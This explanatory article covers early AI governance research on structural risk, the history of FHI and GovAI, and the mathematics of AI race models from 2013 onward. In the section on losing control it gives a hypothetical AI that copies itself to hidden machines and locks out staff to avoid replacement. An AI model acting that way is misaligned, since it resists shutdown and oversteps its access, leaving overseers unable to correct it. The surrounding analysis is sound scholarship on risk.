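# How early AI governance research turned structural risk into races, concentrated power and war

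## Structural risk and the researchers who first studied it

AI governance is the study of how laws, institutions and agreements can steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. It developed alongside AI safety, the technical work of making AI systems behave as their makers intend. Many early governance researchers worried that competing companies or states might build and use AI dangerously even if none of them meant harm and every system worked as designed. Technical work alone could not solve this problem. Since 2019, researchers have called such dangers "structural risk".

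Most of the people who worked on the subject between 2013 and 2020 were at either the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford, or OpenAI, the American AI developer. They looked for parts of the problem that they could study, and settled on races to build AI first, cooperation between companies, concentrated power and nuclear instability.

### Accident, misuse and structure

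Before 2019, writers on AI policy mostly sorted the dangers into accidents and misuse. Accident risk is harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits a cyclist. Misuse risk is harm from a person using a system unethically, as when a fraudster uses a program to imitate a daughter's voice and phones her parents to ask for money.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this scheme misses a lot because it focuses on the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed looking at structure as well. Structural risk arises when a technology changes people's environment and incentives, or when existing incentives push people to use it dangerously. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, gives the example of fossil fuels, which warm the climate even though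 engines work as intended and drivers only want to get to work.

A good rough test for a structural problem is whether the danger would stay about the same if one person acted differently. One driver who switches to a bicycle changes almost nothing, because others under the same pressure carry on. By contrast, a more careful engineer might have prevented the car crash, and the police might have stopped the fraudster.

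The three kinds of risk overlap. Suppose a researcher publishes a powerful language model because publishing advances careers, and a stranger uses it to mass-produce false news. That is misuse with a structural cause. The *Clarifications* post therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, and concludes that it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the term more loosely, for risks that do not quite fit narrow definitions of accident and misuse, such as joblessness or military conflict. The first usage is closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, though the second is easier to use in conversation. The post's author later commented that the labels mostly add needless abstraction, and that it is enough to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence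 or incentives, often in combination.

### Two senses of losing control

People also use "loss of control" to AI for two quite different events.

In a sudden loss of control, a misaligned AI system acts against people and they cannot stop it. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that differ from what its makers or humanity want. For example, a system that runs a company's data centres might detect a plan to replace it, copy itself to machines that the staff do not know about, and lock the staff out. An investigator could then identify the system responsible and probably the date it acted.

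Gradual loss of control means that people lose influence step by step as decisions pass to AI, without any one system rebelling and without a clear moment when control is lost. For example, a retailer might let an AI system set its prices because its rivals' systems react faster than any human can. A few years later it might hand over purchasing, then hiring, then most of its planning. The managers could refuse at each step, but they would lose business. Eventually they and their counterparts at other firms and in government would be approving decisions they can no longer judge.

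The first event was the older concern at FHI. Sandberg (2024) recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute's members asked how far anyone could control a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people. They argued that high intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour, and that dangerous behaviour is a common outcome unless designers work to avoid it. The second event appears in the *Clarifications* post, which points to stories in which competent people with no ill intent hand over more and more to AI because they cannot otherwise stay economically and militarily competitive. The AI's goals still matter in those stories because the systems are misaligned, but competition drives the handover.

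How people lose control is a separate question from why. A structural cause, such as a race between developers, can lead to a sudden loss if one developer hurries, skips the tests and releases a misaligned system that breaks out. Research on races is therefore not necessarily research on gradual loss. Sudden and gradual losses also need different remedies. Containing the system in the data centre would end the sudden emergency, but repairing the retailer's pricing software would leave the retailer under the same pressure as before.

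### FHI, GovAI and the policy researchers at OpenAI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with money from Oxford's James Martin 21st Century School. The institute brought philosophers together with computer scientists, mathematicians and economists, and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. At first it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it spent much of its time on the ethics of human enhancement. According to Sandberg, a long-standing member whose history of the institute is openly partial, AI became its main focus more or less by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or loses its long-term potential. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

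Meanwhile, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a small mathematical model of teams competing to finish the first AI. Governance became its own programme only later, after FHI's members had come to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting developers to adopt it was a separate set of problems.

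Allan Dafoe studied conflict before he turned to AI. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), a notice for a talk at Stanford, describes him as a Yale political scientist who worked on the causes of peace and on reputation and honour as motives for war. In the podcast *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe describes how he moved to AI. One case in his master's thesis already contained the idea behind structural risk. The rulers of nineteenth-century Japan wanted to keep their old order, but foreign military and economic competition made that impossible. For years Dafoe had reassured friends that there was still time because machines could not beat people at the board game Go. When the AI company DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in 2016, he contacted Bostrom instead of waiting for tenure as he had planned.

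The group that followed changed its name several times. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) traces its history to a research group that started at Yale in 2016 and an Oxford programme that started in 2017. It succeeded both in 2018 as part of FHI. In its annual report, GovAI (2018) counted five full-time researchers and a circle of affiliates.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg blames restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty's administration. GovAI's announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, attributes the move to the university's refusal to let Dafoe combine his Oxford post with a senior one DeepMind had offered him. It also mentions lower administrative overhead as an attraction, so the two accounts are fairly similar. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after the faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising and then declined to renew its contracts.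 GovAI continues under Ben Garfinkel, and its *Team* page lists Dafoe as an affiliate and a senior director at Google DeepMind.

The OpenAI researchers came from other disciplines. Amanda Askell had a doctorate in philosophy from New York University, according to the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a Harvard talk, *Having our cake and eating it too* (2019). Gillian Hadfield holds a law degree and an economics doctorate from Stanford, and advised OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. Miles Brundage, whose doctorate is in the social study of science and technology, worked at FHI from 2016 to 2018 and then moved to OpenAI. Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale and an affiliate of GovAI, wrote the 2019 essay with Dafoe, and the two thanked Askell and Brundage for their input. Because these writers belonged to a close circle, their agreement with one another is not worth much as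 independent confirmation.

These researchers wrote for several audiences. In *AI Governance* (2018), Dafoe listed many questions for researchers new to the field. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in *Lawfare* for readers interested in law and national security, and Askell and colleagues addressed AI companies. Dafoe also spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. At OpenAI, policy director Jack Clark did much of the explaining to policymakers and others. In *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an 80,000 Hours interview from early 2019, Clark estimated that talking to them about AI took up perhaps half of his job.

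### Making a broad question workable

Operationalizing a broad idea means turning it into specific things that researchers can model, measure or ask about. For example, they can replace "Will competition make AI dangerous?", which is too broad to answer, with "If five teams race instead of two, how much less care does each one take?", which they can answer at least within a model with explicit assumptions.

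A new field had to do this before it could do much else. Carrick Flynn, who ran recruitment for FHI, explained the difficulty in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). The important questions, about arms races, international trust or the design of institutions for advanced AI, were so tangled and so poorly defined that even very able newcomers could not start on them. Flynn's made-up name for the missing skill was "disentanglement research". Until somebody had done it, Flynn thought, most concrete policy work had to wait, because nobody knew which policies to want. Should there be a national AI laboratory? Strict liability for AI accidents? A wrong answer might be hard to reverse. (The post now carries a label saying that it is no longer endorsed.)

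By May 2018 Dafoe was more hopeful. In the interview with Wiblin, Dafoe said the field had found enough tractable questions for ordinary research to begin, and recommended "modular" projects: economic models of races, case studies of earlier attempts to control a technology, surveys, and forecasts. Dafoe also warned political scientists, who favor quantitative and experimental methods, that they could not run experiments on the future, and urged them to choose questions for their importance rather than for how well they suited those methods.

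That advice is hard to follow, and some of Dafoe's other advice conflicted with it. Dafoe suggested that students who wanted an academic supervisor present AI as a case of something their discipline already studied, such as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Economists already had models of firms racing for a patent, and security scholars already had a theory of nuclear deterrence. A worry that resembled one of these was much easier to put in a form researchers could study than one that did not, and this probably influenced which parts of structural risk received attention first.

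### Three terms from economics

This literature often uses three borrowed terms. A made-up game illustrates the first. Two firms are building the same product, and each can either test it for a month or skip the tests. If both test, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one skips, it reaches the market first and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both skip, neither gains a lead and both have a riskier product, so each gets 1.

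If its rival tests, a firm gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If its rival skips, it gets 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Both firms therefore skip. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and here both firms would have been better off testing and getting 3 each. Armstrong and colleagues also looked for a Nash equilibrium in their model, but their teams choose how much safety to adopt rather than whether to test.

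The two firms also face a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. The political theorist Jon Elster had used a stricter definition, which required that each party do better by not cooperating whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each do better by not cooperating given what it expects the others to do. The difference matters for policy because, under the looser definition, a firm that is willing to test may decline to only because it distrusts its rivals. Better information or a credible promise might then be enough to get it to test.

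A *negative externality* is a harm that falls on people outside the transaction. Askell and colleagues give the example of the 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. A failure could have injured pedestrians and other drivers, who had bought nothing from Volkswagen. A company tends to spend too little on preventing such harm because other people bear much of it.

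The last two are easy to confuse. In a price war, the sellers have a collective action problem, but their customers benefit. Pollution can be both, because it harms the public and can leave the polluters worse off than if they had all agreed to stop. The scores in the made-up game include only what the firms themselves gain and lose. If an untested product can also hurt bystanders, the firms might reach their preferred result of 3 each and still test less than the public would want.

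### The documents in order

- **October 2013:** Armstrong and colleagues publish the racing model as an FHI technical report.
- **August 2018:** Dafoe releases version 1.0 of the GovAI research agenda, more than a year after the first draft of July 2017.
- **February 2019:** Zwetsloot and Dafoe name structural risk in their *Lawfare* essay.
- **July 2019:** Askell and colleagues publish the paper on cooperation between AI companies.
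- **February 2020:** Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues present the Windfall Clause, which Sandberg describes as a mechanism for distributing the benefits of advanced AI widely.

The term "structural risk" came after the first two documents, the 2013 model and the 2018 agenda, so anyone who calls them research on structural risk is applying it retroactively and ought to say so. It fits the agenda fairly closely, because Dafoe was already talking about "extreme systemic risks" from AI in the May 2018 interview, including mass unemployment and unstable nuclear deterrence, and less than a year later he co-wrote the essay that introduced the term. It fits the 2013 model less well, because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had asked a narrower question about how much safety a team will give up to win.

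## The 2013 racing model of unsafe AI development

*Racing to the Precipice* is an eight-page report about several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions, but if the winner has taken too few, its AI causes a disaster that ruins the prize for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues studied how the teams' level of caution depends on the number of teams, their hostility to one another and what they know. For the version published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, they added a sentence to the abstract that made the practical lessons conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models.

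### Teams, capability and precautions

The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, which stands for the talent, money and other resources that let it build AI quickly. Each also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6. Its score is capability minus safety, or 0.3. A rival with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2 scores 0.5 and wins, despite being less capable. This example illustrates the safety-performance trade-off, the assumption that effort spent on safety lowers a developer's chance of finishing first. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom describes two ways the trade-off could arise. Safety work might take another six months after the rest of the AI is finished,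 or a safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, a careful team could lose its lead for either reason.

The winner's AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In the example s is 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 80%, and the loser's higher safety level does not change this.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, a measure of how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

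The remaining quantity, μ (the Greek letter mu), is the upper limit on a team's capability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, two teams will typically be several points apart, and skimping on safety will seldom change the winner. If μ is 0.1, teams can differ in capability by at most a tenth of a point, so a small cut in safety is enough to overtake anyone. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

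Armstrong and colleagues then found the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In their abstract, they write that each team takes "the correct amount" of precautions, by which they mean only the amount that serves the team best given what the others do.

### When no team knows its capability

In one version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the AI research of their day. Organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

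Since nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. We can find s by checking whether one team would gain by lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. It changes the result only if the team would otherwise have come second by less than ε. The probability that the top two teams are that close is about nε/μ, and the probability that this team is the one in second place is 1/n. Multiplying the two gives ε/μ.
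2. Winning is worth s on average, because the AI works with probability s. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × es/μ.
3. The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en)

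If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, both teams settle at a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% risk. If both started at 0.6, a team that cut its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.006 from its better chance of winning and lose 0.005 from the added danger, so it would make the cut. At 0.5 the gain and the loss are both 0.005. At 0.4 a further cut would gain only 0.004, so neither team goes that low. Winning is worth less as the AI becomes more dangerous, which stops the race before safety reaches zero.

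The teams still do worse than if both chose complete safety. Each would then have an even chance of a prize worth 1, or 0.5 on average, but in equilibrium each expects only 0.25. They face a collective action problem, much like the two firms that skipped their tests.

### When each team knows only its own capability

Suppose now that each team learns its own capability, x, but nobody else's. Its safety level then depends on x:

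s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

The maximum is again 1. The denominator, more simply written as 1 + e(n − 1), grows with the number of rivals and with the team's enmity towards them.

Weaker teams take less care because they will probably lose, and the danger of their own AI would then never matter. They may as well cut safety and hope that all their rivals are weak too. A strong team expects to win, and would then face whatever risk it had accepted.

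The exact rule comes from the same balance of gain and cost as before. An abler team still finishes ahead in this equilibrium, so a team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals have less, which has probability (x/μ) raised to the power n − 1. That is how often it pays the cost of a cut. The gain takes more care to work out, because abler teams spend part of their advantage on safety, which bunches the scores more closely than the capabilities. If s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability, a cut of ε overtakes every rival within ε/(1 − s′(x)) in capability. After the common factors cancel, the condition for equilibrium is

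e(n − 1) × s(x) = x × (1 − s′(x))

If safety is a fixed fraction k of capability, then e(n − 1)k = 1 − k, so k = 1/(en − e + 1).

With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. If μ is also 1, the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of 0.5, the same level every team chose when it knew nothing, and all other teams choose less. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 1 averages two thirds, so the winner's safety level averages one third and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

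### When every capability is public

If every team knows every capability, only the top two matter. Let Δ (delta) be the leader's advantage over the second team in capability. The leader's safety level is

s = Δ/e

up to the usual maximum of 1. To see why, suppose the leader chooses some level s. The second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ, so a win would be worth less than s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which is the same as saying that s is no more than Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it goes exactly that far.

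If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. Its rival could win only by dropping below 0.3, and it already gets 0.3 from the leader's probable success (half of 0.6), so it doesn't lower its safety level. Closer races are more dangerous. With a lead of only 0.05, the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.1, and the probability of disaster would be 90%.

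The average lead among n teams is μ/(n + 1). With two teams and e = μ = 1, the average lead is one third, so the risk is 67%. This exactly matches the previous case because both rules give a risk of 1 − μ/(n + 1) when e = 1 and μ is at most 1.

When μ is larger than e, some leads are longer than the leader needs for complete safety, and the surplus buys nothing. Armstrong and colleagues allow for this by adding a term to the average risk:

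1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ)

### How information changes the risk

These are the risks of disaster that follow from the paper's formulas, rounded to the nearest percentage point:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
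| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

According to the abstract, the danger increases as the teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call this an *information hazard*, Bostrom's term for harm from true knowledge. The second row fits the claim, since the risk climbs from 0% to 33% to 42%. The third row does not fit, because two teams that know only their own capabilities face a risk of 56%, and publishing both capabilities lowers it to 42%.

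According to the body of the paper, which is more careful than its abstract, complete ignorance is always safest, but public information can be safer than private information when μ and enmity (e) are both low. The effect of enmity helps explain why. When capabilities are public, only the ratio of μ to e matters, so halving enmity has the same effect as doubling μ. This is why 42% appears in both the second and third rows.

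Lower enmity reduces risk less when capabilities are private. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk is still about 33% as enmity approaches zero. The teams then hardly care who wins, but they still care how careful the winner is, so each takes risks partly to keep a more reckless team from winning. A team with a capability of 0.5, for example, chooses a safety level of about 0.5. If it chose complete safety instead, it would lose to any rival, even one with a capability of 0.2 and a safety level of about 0.2.

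At high μ, private information becomes safer than public information. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if that capability is low, so the winner is careless only if every team is weak, which soon becomes very unlikely as μ grows. When capabilities are public, the winner is careless if the top two teams are close in capability, and this remains fairly common. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, private and public information are equally risky at a μ of about 1.7.

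In the model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. That would be hard to arrange, since a team learns about its own capability by trying to build the AI. Telling teams about their rivals' capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous. In 2017, Bostrom wrote that openness about capabilities might worsen a race "in some models" while helping society to oversee AI and adapt to it.

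### The effect of more teams

Adding a team never makes the race safer when teams have no information or when capabilities are public. With no information, e = 1 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the safety level from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the risk from 50% to 80%. When capabilities are public, the same change shortens the average lead from a third of μ to a sixth, so the leader has to give up more safety to stay ahead.

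Private information is the exception, since adding teams can lower the risk when μ is high. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% at a μ of 1 and from 19% to 44% at a μ of 2, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% at a μ of 5. The risk is the same for two and five teams, about 5%, at a μ near 3.8.

Adding teams has two opposite effects. Each team takes less care at any given capability because it has more rivals to beat. But only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. The second effect is larger only when capability matters a great deal, and the race is already fairly safe in that case. A government that did not know μ would therefore be unwise to treat this exception as a reason to encourage more teams. In these examples, it could gain about two percentage points if μ were 5, but lose 25 if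 μ were 2.

### The proposed remedies

One of several practical suggestions Armstrong and colleagues drew from the model is to raise μ by favouring technical approaches in which risk-taking gains a developer little. They thought that the technology would largely determine μ, but that funders might still prefer some research paths to others. For two teams with e = 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 eliminates the risk when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and halves it when each team knows only its own.

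Another is to reduce enmity by building trust between groups and nations, agreeing on common aims, sharing discoveries or setting up joint projects. Bostrom's later examples include companies holding shares in one another. A company that owns part of its rival earns something if the rival wins, so it loses less by coming second.

In the same article, however, Bostrom worried that publishing algorithms and source code would narrow the gap between competitors and make it harder for a leader to pause. The public-information rule sets the leader's safety level at Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity. Sharing makes the leader more careful by lowering enmity, but it also shortens the lead, which has the opposite effect. If it halved both, the safety level would not change. Bostrom therefore treated openness about safety techniques separately, and thought it clearly good as long as it did not reveal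 too much else.

If the teams trusted each other, they could also agree on more safety than they would choose at equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggested considering such agreements when the race is particularly dangerous, for example when μ is low.

Armstrong and colleagues also recommended encouraging groups to merge. In the model, a merger only reduces the number of teams, and the merged team is no more capable on average than any other. Real mergers would combine talent and money and might produce a clear leader, so the formulas could understate the benefit when capabilities are public. Splitting teams up would help only in the rare cases where extra teams reduce the risk, and the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

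The paper's weakest advice is about information. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams share more about their capabilities when μ and enmity are low, and keep them secret when either is higher. But they gave no way to measure μ or enmity, and they noted that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements require.

### What the model takes as given

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody estimated μ or e from real laboratories. To simplify the mathematics, the model also assumes that capabilities are evenly spread and that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) calls the rule that the highest score always wins a "strong assumption". The directions of the effects are more useful than their sizes, but even the directions depend on the safety-performance trade-off.

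Miles Brundage questioned that trade-off in comments on the race model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which closely resembles this one. *Superintelligence 28* (2015), a guide for an online reading group, quotes the comments. Brundage pointed out that customers might reward careful companies, and that many AI researchers seemed to care about safety for its own sake. Future systems might also need long and frequent contact with people to work well, in which case safety and performance could improve together. Brundage thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality, and valuable mainly for testing assumptions and inspiring richer models.

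A member of the reading group replied that researchers should concentrate on cases where incentives do not favour safety, because there is little to fix where they already do. This is a reasonable way to choose what to study, but it does not show how common those cases are. A reader who forgot how the case was chosen could easily take the model as evidence that racing developers will cut corners.

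The model treats the disaster itself even more simply. Armstrong and colleagues mention arguments that the first true AIs could be extremely powerful, and dangerous unless people control them carefully. They also mention research on precautions that would give an AI values compatible with human ones. But they write, "In this paper, we won't go that far," and assume only that a disaster has some definite probability and that skimping on precautions raises it.

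The disaster they had in mind was therefore a failure to control the first powerful AI, but the model represents it only as the number 1 − s. It leaves out what the AI wants, how it escapes control and whether anyone could stop it. The danger also does not depend on how capable the AI is, whereas in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) it rises with capability and falls as safety research accumulates.

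The model contains so little that is specific to AI that it applies equally well to other technologies, as Armstrong and colleagues noted. The same equations could describe laboratories racing to engineer a virus. Bova and colleagues note that the disaster need not be permanent. It only has to be equally bad for every team, as it would be if an accident led governments to ban the technology.

The simple treatment also assumes, rather optimistically, that any team can be certain of avoiding disaster by choosing s = 1 and giving up one point of score. That is possible only if someone has already solved what Bostrom calls the *control problem*, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The teams also know exactly how safe they are. In the model, a team without rivals would choose complete safety, so competition is the only source of danger. Real developers without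 rivals might do all the safety work they could think of and still build something they could not control.

The model also fixes the timing of the disaster, which happens either when the winner builds its AI or never. This is much closer to a sudden loss of control than to a gradual one. If the AI works, the model ends with a successful and profitable project. Only the teams have payoffs, so harm to the rest of the world counts only to the extent that the teams care about it.

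These limits matter when later writers cite the paper in arguments about losing control of AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite it among their sources for the claim that competition could encourage programmers to loosen restraints. The model supports that claim if precautions slow developers down. It cannot support the further claim that loosened restraints would let an AI escape human control, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed the link between carelessness and disaster. Rendall and colleagues argue for that link separately, with evidence that AI systems already break rules and deceive people.

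## What later race models changed

Two assumptions shape most of the 2013 results: the team with the highest score always wins, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Later researchers relaxed both and also let rivals wait, watch one another and change course. These changes weakened several of the 2013 conclusions and reversed a few.

### When a small lead no longer guarantees victory

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of the 2013 set-up, with two states in place of n teams, but they allowed for luck. If a state leads by d in score (capability minus safety), it wins with probability

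1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is *decisiveness*, a measure of how likely a small lead in performance is to win the race. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins and the states choose the same safety levels as in the 2013 model, which describes the most decisive race possible.

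The difference is largest when two states are equally capable and both know it. Under the 2013 rule, a lead of zero means no safety at all, so disaster is certain. If m is finite, a state that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by only mε/4. With enmity e, the same comparison of gain and cost as in the 2013 model then balances at

s = 2/(me)

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. With e = 1, both states take every precaution when m is 2 or less. They choose a safety level of 0.2 at m = 10 and 0.04 at m = 50.

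A forum post from 2018, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, had already traced the danger in the 2013 model to the assumption that the faster team always wins. This assumption creates a "cliff" in the payoffs. A team that is just behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a tiny amount of safety. Without the cliff, a small shift of resources from safety to speed raises the team's chance of winning only slightly. Suppose the shift raises that chance by 1% and lowers the team's chance of building a safe AI by 0.5%, both relative to their current values. The shift is then worthwhile only if the team expects a rival's victory to be worth less than half as much to it as its own.

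The post also helps explain why the 2013 model found races safest when teams did not know one another's capabilities. Such teams cannot tell at what point a small change in safety would decide the winner, so uncertainty makes their expected chance of winning change gradually, much as luck does.

One commenter thought that most of the pressure comes from steady rewards for slightly better AI rather than from the cliff, since a company with nothing profitable to show cannot pay for a large research team. That would be a race with hundreds of rounds and no finish line, which neither the 2013 model nor its successor with decisiveness describes.

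### What rivals do when they learn each other's strength

Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. If the states learn that one is far ahead, the weaker one has little to gain from cutting safety and the stronger one has room to be careful. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger except in highly decisive races, so public information about capabilities is usually safer than private.

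In the main example, μ (the upper limit on capability) is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Public information is safer when m, which sets how reliably a lead wins, is below about 6, and riskier when m is above it. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, so openness can become the riskier choice even when the leader is far from certain to win. As m grows without limit, however, the 2013 formulas give nearly the same risk, about 49%, whether information is public or secret.

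When capabilities are public, races quickly become safer as luck is added. In the 2013 equilibrium, the leader spends its whole lead on extra safety, so the two states finish with equal scores. Even a little luck then greatly reduces the advantage a state gains from a small cut in safety, and both states become more careful. When capabilities are private, the scores are usually further apart, so a little luck hardly changes who is likely to win, and a state that knows it is weak continues to take risks.

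A race in which states know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, is never riskier than one in which each state knows only its own. This result from 2013 still holds at every level of decisiveness.

The historical evidence for these models is weaker than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how a state behaves when it wrongly believes it is behind. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had four. But it had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after the Americans knew they were ahead. The example also shows how many missiles were built, not whether either side neglected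 precautions.

In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add that leading AI laboratories published their results and still invested heavily in safety, which they consider contrary to the 2013 model's prediction. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the model also predicts some spending on safety whenever one team has a lead.

### When the loser's system is dangerous too

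A state losing a race may still test what it has built, and the test may go wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety be a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. The winner's weight is γ (gamma), which ranges from 1, as in the 2013 model, to 0.5, where both states' safety levels count equally.

Sharing responsibility in this way makes the race more dangerous. When neither state knows any capabilities and enmity is 1, the equilibrium safety level is multiplied by γ, so a level of 0.5 falls to 0.25 if both states matter equally. Each state's precautions still slow it down as much as before, but they now provide only half of the safety it has if it wins. The loser is also likely to be the weaker and more reckless state.

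A state that expects to lose has more reason to be careful if its own system could spoil a rival's success, provided it places some value on that success. In the model, this incentive only partly offsets the other effects.

### When a laggard gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper marked as preliminary, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) asked when a state that is behind will deploy a technology it does not yet understand. In their model, two states learn about the technology over time, and in each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk. A state's payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster.

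In a simplified case, the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 and losing is worth −e, where e is the laggard's enmity toward its rival. Waiting is therefore worth −e, and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.6e, so the laggard deploys if e is above 0.25. If its chance of winning is only 10% and the risk of disaster is the same, e has to be above 0.5. A laggard is therefore most dangerous when it hates to lose and has a real chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to take such a risk to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

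In the 2013 model, a smaller lead always meant less safety when capabilities were public. In this later model, a tie can be safer than a gap, because a hostile and fairly capable laggard deploys in desperation when it is behind, but if it catches up it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, it waits while it is behind, and the danger rises as it catches up.

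In this model, safety research can also make the race more dangerous. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard holds back if deploying its most powerful version carries an 18% risk of disaster. If researchers reduce that risk to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, which raises the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues call this *risk compensation*. It stops being a problem once the technology is safe enough, and it matters less between bitter enemies, who might have deployed the technology anyway.

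### Whether more competitors make a race riskier

In the 2013 model, adding teams usually increases the danger. Polborn (2025) found the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In this model, each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but if any player loosens its restrictions past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

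These are the risks of catastrophe in his numerical example, in which the keenest player values winning at a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost:

| Players | Less decisive contest | More decisive contest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

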